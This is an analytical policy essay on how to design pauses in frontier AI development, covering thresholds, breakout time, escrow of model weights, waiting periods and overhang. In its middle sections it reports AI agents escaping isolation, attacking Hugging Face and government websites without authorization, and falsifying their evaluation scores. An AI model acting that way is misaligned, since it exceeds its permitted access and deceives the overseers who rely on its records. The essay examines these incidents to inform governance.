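Developers could also cheat, either to avoid a pause or to cause one. To avoid one, they might train a model to pass the tests or release a different version from the one the auditor saw. (OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one auditors had examined.) Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the test questions secret, changing the tests and checking that the released version matches the audited one. To cause a pause, a leading developer might report a false danger to hold back its competitors. Where each developer has its own auditor, a developer that is behind might do the same to catch up. Openness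 about the tests and protection for whistleblowers would make both kinds of cheating riskier, since a company could hardly carry them out without several teams knowing.

Events in 2026 supported their low opinion of the voluntary version. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training, which was in effect the second step, but the third did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to stop training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

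### Too early, too late

If the threshold comes too early, the evidence will be thin and few people will believe in the danger. A pause that seems pointless makes the next one harder to get. Alaga and Schuett worried about this "boy who cried wolf" effect and thought the 2023 open letter had already caused some of it. If the threshold comes too late, the front-runner no longer needs the others. MacAskill wants his threshold to come before that point, which could arrive once the front-runner's AI systems can replace its foreign suppliers and defend it against theft and sabotage.

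The parties can ease this problem by setting more than one threshold. An early one could start inspections, reporting and a rehearsal of the pause, and a later one could start the pause. The early steps would be a small burden if the alarm proved false. OpenAI uses its High level for self-improvement partly in this way. By the time a model reaches that level, OpenAI should have made significant progress on the safeguards that a Critical model would need.

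An early threshold also leaves more time to catch cheating. A pause holds developers at about the level of the threshold, so the higher that level is, the less time a secret project needs to reach dangerous capabilities. In nuclear arms control, the equivalent period is called *breakout time*. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran limited its centrifuges and uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. A slightly larger stock of uranium would not have been dangerous in itself, but the negotiators wanted other governments to have time to notice and respond.

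Suppose that AI models become gravely dangerous at a time horizon of 432 hours, an invented figure that is four doublings above the 27 hours METR found for public models. At a steady pace, the breakout time is 3.6 months times the number of doublings left. The last column below instead assumes that each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, because better models speed up research.

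| Time horizon at which the pause starts | Breakout time at a steady pace | Breakout time if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 14.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 54 hours | 10.8 months | 7.0 months |
| 108 hours | 7.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 216 hours | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |

If inspectors need six months to find a secret project and stop it, a threshold of 108 hours is low enough at a steady pace but too high if progress accelerates. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, so a careful designer would aim for much more time than the inspectors need. A secret project would probably have fewer chips than a leading company, which would slow it down. But a leaked research method could shorten the breakout time for everybody, so the agreement should allow the parties to lower the permitted level during the pause. A lower threshold gives inspectors more time, but it also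 makes the danger harder to demonstrate.

Developers also keep working while experts examine the evidence. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of two months between crossing the threshold and declaring it multiplies the time horizon by

> 2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.47

A pause meant to start at 27 hours would therefore start at about 40. A lag of two weeks would raise the figure only to about 30 hours, whereas six months would raise it to about 86. To hold models at 27 hours despite a two-month lag, the parties would have to set the threshold at about 18. At a steady pace, the lag also comes straight off the breakout time, so two months of deliberation leave inspectors with two months less. (A real company advances in jumps, as it finishes each new model, so a short lag may make no difference or a great deal.)

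### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in 2026

OpenAI's policy treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

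Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports why outside experts thought the models behind the July break-in might have reached this level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the prototype very much appeared to meet the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that it met them on a plain reading, but pointed out that the wording is open to argument. For example, it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the tier.

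OpenAI had a similar dispute in February, when critics accused it of omitting safeguards that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the policy required those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. In both cases, OpenAI interpreted the policy itself and stood to lose from a strict reading.

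OpenAI (2026) called the break-in unprecedented, confirmed which models were involved, and promised a review under its policy. It has never publicly placed the prototype at the Critical level. But in its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the second test. OpenAI could argue that many agents did this together, whereas the policy refers to what "a model" can do.

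METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A threshold based on tests of single agents could therefore miss what the same model can do in a group.

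The agents also tried to deceive the automated scoring. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had altered the records its graders and monitors used. These agents were trying to raise their scores. A model trying to avoid a pause would have to lower its scores instead, but that would also be tampering with the evidence the threshold depends on.

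METR did not rule on the Critical tier. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mostly on events between July 7 and 13. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They had over a thousand transcripts, too many to read themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The inquiry is good evidence about how the agents under investigation behaved, but it does not settle whether the company should have stopped sooner.

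According to its records, OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the test causing the trouble, but the staff on call advised that ending it was unnecessary. After a further alert on July 5, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed cyber testing two days later. It began ending the tests only after another alert on July 19. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decisive alert, close to the two-month lag in the example above. The May observation did not prove that the model was Critical, but that kind of warning ought to start an inquiry.

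OpenAI then stopped a considerable part of its work, though far from all of it. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It also stopped many research jobs in which models could run code. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

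Meanwhile a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, had come close to the threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both Astra and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

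On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. The evidence included new flaws Astra had found in a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on August 28. It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

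OpenAI's defense is that it spent those weeks building and testing safeguards. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried to, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, did so in 56 per cent of runs. OpenAI also gained more than three weeks by acting on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But the promise to "halt" left OpenAI free to decide when it had reached the threshold, which safeguards were good enough and how much work could continue in the meantime. Other companies could not have relied on that promise to know when OpenAI would stop, or for how long.

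### Who should declare it, and how sure they should be

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to accept it, and a board committee oversees them. These people know the models best, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. In an agreement between several developers, the developer in the lead usually has a motive to deny that the threshold has been reached, and those behind have a motive to announce it, so no developer should make that decision alone.

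A missed alarm can do lasting harm, while a false one costs time and money. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the cost of a needless pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

> *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, the parties should pause whenever the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. "We cannot rule it out" may then be a better standard than "we are convinced", provided the doubt is based on evidence.

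Such a standard, however, produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Pausing is still right under the formula, because a flagged model has a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if developers stop cooperating after several unnecessary pauses, each false alarm also makes a later pause less likely to work, and *F* has to include that effect.

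A second, independent test of equal quality would help. If the parties continued the pause only for models that failed both tests, the number of safe models held back would fall from 95 to about 10, but the number of dangerous models that got through would rise from 5 to about 10. Of the models that failed the first test and passed the second, 5 per cent would still be dangerous, which is very close to the break-even point. Passing the second test would therefore barely justify lifting the pause, and a gradual restart with further tests would be safer. In practice, two tests often share blind spots, for example if both examine agents one at a time, and the second then adds less than calculated here.

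The parties could therefore let one body start a pause and another decide whether to prolong it. An auditor or a government testing institute could order a short stop on reasonable suspicion, and a panel with members from several countries would have to confirm or lift it by a fixed date. Similarly, OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious internal alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An international panel would need far longer than 30 minutes, but the burden of proof could be the same, with work stopping unless someone shows that it is safe to continue.

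The panel would also need a rule for missing evidence, since a developer that can delay a verdict by withholding data has a strong incentive to do so. When a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's policy is to assume the highest level of ability that the evidence reasonably allows. Similarly, if a developer refuses to let auditors in, the parties could presume that it has crossed the threshold until it grants them access.

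## Choosing what to halt, slow or hold in escrow

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month. Any company bound by the pause would need to know whether it could still run small experiments, use its newest model to write research code, or sell its existing models. Building and using AI involves several kinds of work, and an agreement can stop one while allowing the others to continue.

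### What each hold leaves running

| What the parties hold | What keeps running | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Algorithm research, small experiments, chip purchases, all use of existing models | Fairly easily, from chips and electricity |
| Algorithm research | Large runs that use known methods, all use of existing models | Hardly at all without people inside the company |
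| Use of new models for AI research | Research by people and older models, safety work, sales | Only from the company's internal records |
| Public release | Everything inside the company, including AI research by the unreleased model | Easily |
| Particular uses, such as claiming resources in space | All AI development | Easily for mines, less easily for software |

Large training runs are the most visible target. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, points out that these runs need special buildings and immense amounts of energy, which are hard to hide. But stopping them may achieve little if researchers keep working. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed *pretraining* (the first and largest part of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must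 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the run will start later but with better methods.

Algorithm research is the hardest stage to hold. A few people can develop an idea on modest hardware, and nobody outside need ever know.

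A hold on using new models for AI research directly targets recursive self-improvement. People and older models can continue that research, and customers can use the new models for everything else.

Holding back public release protects people from criminals who would misuse a model, but the developer can still use that model to build a better one. The gap between the company's models and those everyone else can examine may grow. Such a hold might help a government worried about cyberattacks a lot, but it would do very little for one worried about recursive self-improvement.

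A hold on a particular use, such as the Waiting Agreement's ban on space claims, places almost no burden on developers today. But it keeps open only the question it covers, and only while the parties can still enforce it.

### Halting development

A halt forbids an activity completely, so any instance an inspector finds is a violation, but the drafters still have to define the activity. PauseAI would stop the development of general models that have more than 10¹² parameters (weights), take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or are likely to exceed the abilities of GPT-4. The last condition is meant to catch small but dangerous models, though PauseAI admits it is tricky to enforce because developers can't easily predict a model's abilities before training it. A fixed limit can also become outdated quickly. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and companies now sell far more capable models.

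PauseAI would let an authority approve some training runs so that safety researchers could learn from larger systems. This answers the objection that a halt would also stop safety research, but inspectors who found a large run would have to check whether it was approved and complied with the terms of its approval.

The agreement should also cover what happens to the idle chips and staff. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety work when it paused frontier training in August. Another company might instead use its idle chips for thousands of small experiments that improve its next model.

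The main drawback of a halt is losing whatever the stopped work would have produced. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

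Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, whereas Lifland expects to need many years, far longer than the American lead over China. No direct evidence supports either estimate, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

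### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei published his first essay on September 12, 2026. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had since changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

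His remedy was to keep training models while giving companies enough time to make them safe. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
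3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. The other two are requests to competitors and governments. They depend on each other, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China.

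Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government.

In the November essay, Amodei asked for a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

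- a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding
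- capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

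| What Anthropic is holding | For how long | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models, from research on making AI more capable | 14 days per model | Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Release depends on better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse |

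Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving model capabilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following.

These are real disadvantages in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Parekh reports Amodei saying. But Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, and it alone judges whether January's conditions are good enough.

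### What a waiting period would slow

A company might take *g* days to build each generation of AI, relying on its newest model to build the next. If it must wait *w* days before using each new model, each generation takes *g* + *w* days, a fractional increase of *w*/*g*.

| Days to build a generation | Extra time with a 14-day wait | Extra time with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12 per cent | 75 per cent |
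| 30 | 47 per cent | 300 per cent |
| 10 | 140 per cent | 900 per cent |

A short wait between generations makes little difference while each one takes months to build, but it matters more as AI takes over the work and the cycle shortens. Even if AI could build its successor overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. The wait does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

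These figures exaggerate the delay, because people and older models keep improving AI during the wait. Lifland tried to allow for this, and estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. His assumptions for the longer wait were generous: it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He considers his estimates highly uncertain.

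In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations would bring AI beyond human control and that no progress would happen during the waits. Anthropic's promised 14-day waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he thinks even 14 days would have some effect and let companies practise the technique.

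The wording could make a large difference. If the wait applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could make ten small improvements and claim that none of them was significant. Unfinished models can also be useful, so a wait that starts at the end of training would give a developer a reason never to declare training finished. The exemption for safety work is hard to police, because a model that finds mistakes in the code of a safety experiment can find them in any other training code.

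### Agreeing on a measure of speed

A waiting period sets the pace in days, which anyone can count. Lifland thinks a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research is more promising than Amodei's fifth element, which would let a company advance if its safeguards kept up. A cap also slows algorithm research somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safeguards. But better methods let a company do more with the same chips, so the cap would have to fall over time to keep the pace steady.

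Measuring capabilities directly would be closer to what the parties care about. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's second essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes these as evolving limits that would accompany shared safety standards. OpenAI has also suggested judging capability by *perplexity*, and Parekh reports that Amodei credited it for this. Perplexity usually measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. It gives a continuous score that doesn't depend on a list of tasks, but a dangerous new skill can change the score only slightly, and a company can measure it only after at least partly training a model.

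An agreement could combine these measures. A cap on research computing would set the general pace, a waiting period would delay the use of the newest model in AI research, and the parties would use capability tests to decide when to tighten either one. To include China, governments would need to agree on the measures beforehand. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

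### Putting a finished model in escrow

Escrow makes sense when someone has already built a dangerous capability, or when a company will agree to wait only if it can finish its model first. Two older arrangements are useful precedents.

Stansfield Turner, an American admiral who had directed the CIA, proposed "strategic escrow" for nuclear warheads in the 1990s and described it in his book *Caging the Nuclear Genie* (1997). The United States would take perhaps a thousand warheads off its missiles and store them well away from the launchers. Russian observers would count the warheads going in and notice if any came out. They couldn't stop the Americans from taking the warheads back, but they could warn Moscow. Turner hoped Russia would do the same, so that both sides could reduce the danger without first spending years negotiating a treaty.

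Software companies use escrow for a different purpose. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to repair the program. The supplier therefore deposits the source code, the human-readable version of the program, with a neutral agent. If the supplier fails in a way the contract specifies, the agent gives the bank the code. The supplier can usually dispute the release first. Some agents also check that the deposit is complete and that they can build a working program from it.

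| | Turner's warheads | Source code | An AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The owner | A neutral agent | A neutral body without enough chips to run the model widely |
| Keys | The owner alone | The agent alone | Several holders, none of whom can open it alone |
| Release | Whenever the owner chooses | Bankruptcy or another failure named in the contract | Agreed tests passed, or a default rule at the end date |
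| Inspection | Foreign observers count warheads in and out | The agent checks that the code is complete | Inspectors check the vault and the developer's computers |
| Penalty for early use | The other side takes its own warheads back | Damages in court | A forfeited deposit, and rivals no longer have to wait |

In an AI escrow, the developer could encrypt the weights and give them to a custodian, who would keep them on machines without an internet connection. Five other bodies would hold shares of the key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a key so that any three shares reconstruct it but two reveal nothing about it.

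Requiring more shares makes the vault harder to open improperly, but also harder to open when it should be opened. In the next table, each keyholder decides independently, with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper opening and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a proper one.

| Shares needed | Chance of an improper opening | Chance that a proper release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
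| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 67 per cent |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree looks sensible on these numbers, but real keyholders don't decide independently. If three of them are close allies of one government, that government may effectively hold the key. The parties should choose keyholders who are unlikely to make the same mistake or yield to the same pressure.

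The conditions for release need as much care as the restrictions on access. The contract might require that the model pass specified safety tests, that the developer install certain controls, and that an independent panel confirm both. It could also permit a limited release, such as letting medical researchers use the model inside the vault. And it should state what happens if a rival builds an equally capable model outside the escrow, because keeping the depositor's model in escrow would then bring little benefit.

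Inspectors can compare the deposited file's digital fingerprint with one recorded at the start to confirm that the file hasn't changed. Safety researchers will need to run the model to learn whether it is fit for release, so the vault must include a secure place to test it. The July break-in began in a test environment that was supposed to be closed, which is a reason to make this part of the vault much more secure than an ordinary laboratory.

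A penalty deters early use only if it exceeds *G*/*d*, where *G* is what early use is worth to the developer and *d* is the probability that inspectors catch it. A developer that stood to gain $5 billion and had a 50 per cent chance of getting caught would have to forfeit more than $10 billion. If early use gave the developer lasting power over everyone else, no deposit could be large enough, and the parties would have to make early use physically difficult.

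### Where AI differs from warheads

Removing a warhead from storage leaves one fewer in the store, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A model with 10¹² weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. The fingerprint shows that the deposited copy is intact, but not that it is the only copy. To be confident that no other copies exist, inspectors would have to be present before training ended, and the developer would have to train the model on computers that it couldn't secretly copy from.

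The people who built an escrowed model still know how they did it. OpenAI's encrypted prototype was about the same size as a model the company was already selling, so OpenAI could presumably train another like it. Without a limit on new training runs, escrow therefore delays a developer only by the time it needs to repeat the work. Competitors also learn that the capability is possible, which may encourage them to pursue it.

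An organisation that held the best models of several companies in escrow would have the most valuable collection of AI models in the world. Governments would try to influence it and spies would try to steal from it. It would help to keep the keys elsewhere and to store the weights far from the large numbers of chips needed to run many copies at once. Separating weights from chips resembles Turner's separation of warheads from missiles. But engineers need time to put warheads back on missiles, while a company with a hidden copy of the weights and its own data centre might need only minutes to start running the model. Warning of a violation would therefore, on its own, protect the parties to an AI agreement much less than it would protect the parties to Turner's.

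Waiting also reduces the depositor's lead. If competitors are three months behind, they will have caught up by the time a model has spent six months in escrow. Escrow is therefore easier to accept when all the leading companies deposit their models together.

### Models held back in 2026

Developers and the US government held back several models in 2026, though none of these holds was a full escrow.

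OpenAI came closest to holding a model in escrow when it locked away its research prototype after the July break-in. But OpenAI was both the depositor and the custodian. Its statement, which Nolan quotes, contains no condition for reopening the model and no role for outside inspectors. OpenAI lost few sales from the hold because it had never intended to release the prototype.

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was a successor to the Astra model that had crossed the Critical threshold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November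 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited only weeks for a newer version. A promise to withhold one named model does not prevent the release of a newer one, so an agreement has to cover successors too.

OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before it announced that delay. Its agents had exceeded their instructions, and some had entered government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Like Anthropic's condition for January, this one depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot measure.

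Governments can also impose a hold on a company's models. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely offline for several weeks in the summer to comply with US export controls, then restored access. US officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities and forced OpenAI to delay its full release and divide access into restricted tiers. Nolan writes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

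| Hold | What stopped | Who decided when to end it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prototype | Training and use | OpenAI | OpenAI announced no condition for reopening it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All access | The US government | Users regained access after several weeks |

The government's intervention reached two competitors within about two months, faster than any treaty could have. But neither company could have known in advance what would trigger a hold or end it. That uncertainty gives a developer a reason to hide new capabilities from officials. If the conditions were published, the developer would have an incentive to meet them.

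### When chips and ideas pile up

Critics argue that a halt would store up progress and release it suddenly. Companies would keep buying better chips and discovering better methods, and when the halt ended they could combine them in one enormous training run. People who study AI policy call this stored potential an *overhang*.

PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose's version of the argument. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. If this continued through a pause of *T* years, chips would improve by a factor of 2^(*T*/2.5), or 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would make the whole improvement available immediately.

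Better methods could add much more. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. The table below combines the two trends, on the pessimistic assumption that a pause on large training runs slows neither.

| Length of pause | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Combined gain |
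|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02-fold | 1.09-fold | 1.12-fold |
| 1 year | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 180-fold | about 720-fold |

So the objection has little force against MacAskill's one-month pause, but it is serious for one that lasts years.

One reply is that chip companies invest because AI companies buy their chips, so a long halt would reduce spending and slow improvements in chips. This is plausible, but customers would still want chips to run existing models. PauseAI also considers an overhang unlikely, but it still supports pausing relevant work on chips and algorithms too. It concedes that algorithm work is much harder to police. Researchers who couldn't do large training runs would probably discover less than the table implies, because some ideas show their benefits only at large scale.

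Another reply is that the jump would at worst bring AI back to where it would have been without a pause. The parties would still have had the extra time, but they would lose the chance to adjust gradually. If companies made up for a one-year pause within three months of restarting, they would fit 15 months of progress into three, and safety testers would have one-fifth of the usual time for each advance.

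PauseAI's remaining answer is that training should not restart until developers know how to build safe AI. But the stored chips would still be there, and a new safety method may fail if models suddenly become far larger than any it was tested on. A gradual restart deals with this more directly. The parties could let the effective computing power of a training run, counting both chips and training methods, grow by half at a time and test the resulting models before each further increase. A 3.7-fold overhang would then take four steps to use up, and the 720-fold one would take 17.

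A gradual restart does not help if someone breaks the agreement before it ends. The cheater could use everything that had built up during the pause, and its first jump in capability would be larger with each year of waiting. The buildup also shortens the breakout time inspectors rely on. An agreement for a long pause on training should therefore limit how many advanced chips each party may accumulate, or keep the surplus in storage where other parties can count it.

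## Setting the length of the pause and planning its use

If a rival keeps working during a pause, the leader's advantage shrinks. How long the pause can last therefore depends on how large the lead is, how much of it the leader wants to keep, and how much the leader slows down.

### How much time a lead can buy

Let *L* be the lead in months and *R* the reserve that the leader wants to have left at the end. If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed while the rival carries on as before, the lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month. The pause can therefore last

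> *T* = (*L* − *R*) / (1 − *s*)

A leader that is six months ahead and wants to keep a three-month lead can halt completely for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way, the models that follow the pause arrive three months late. During a halt, researchers have a fixed set of models to study, while at half speed they also see newer ones.

| Lead | Longest full halt that keeps three months | Longest period at half speed |
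|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The reserve has to cover mistakes in estimating the lead, as well as the time it takes to get large training runs going again.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group of forecasters, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods and would then have less to copy. A halt that preserved three months of the American lead could last one to five months on the first estimate and about nine on the second.

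Both of these are judgments, and a secret Chinese model could make them wrong. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, but nobody can convert that directly into months of lead. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model could also erase much of the lead in a day. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that slowing down while urgently improving security might leave the United States further ahead than racing would.

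A single company could pause alone for a few weeks at most before using up its reserve, because its American competitors are only a few months behind. A law that bound all American companies would let them pause for longer by using their larger lead over China. Since the estimate of that lead may be wrong, the law should require regular checks on Chinese progress and allow companies to speed up again if the reserve is at risk.

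If the rival also slows, to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, the denominator becomes *r* − *s*. When both sides slow equally, the lead stays the same and no longer limits the length of the pause. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, and that an international agreement could gain years or even decades. US House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium therefore applies to a one-sided pause but not to a joint one.

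China may object to a joint pause because an equal halt would preserve the American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls to slow down as an attempt to contain China. China might accept a shared ceiling on capabilities more readily than an equal halt, because it could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling.

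### What different lengths are for

Once the lead no longer limits the pause, its length should depend on what the parties want to finish. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generally favors waiting months or a few years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which delays superintelligence by ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a ban with no end date. Bostrom disputes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

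| Proposal | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | One month, which delegates can extend | Draft treaties without giving up the lead |
| The open letter of 2023 | At least six months | Write shared safety protocols |
| AI Futures Project, for the US alone | About a year at most | Reduce the danger before China catches up |
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Advance alignment by studying current models |
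| Bostrom | Usually months or a few years, late in development | Study a finished system before deploying it widely |
| *AI 2040* | About ten years | Solve alignment with the help of expert-level AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No end date | Wait until people understand alignment far better |

A month is short even for drafting treaties. The San Francisco conference that wrote the United Nations Charter in 1945 took about nine weeks, even though the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. The American constitutional convention of 1787 took nearly four months. MacAskill's delegates would have to cover many subjects at once. In a month they might agree on interim rules and a timetable, but probably not on finished treaties on all of them.

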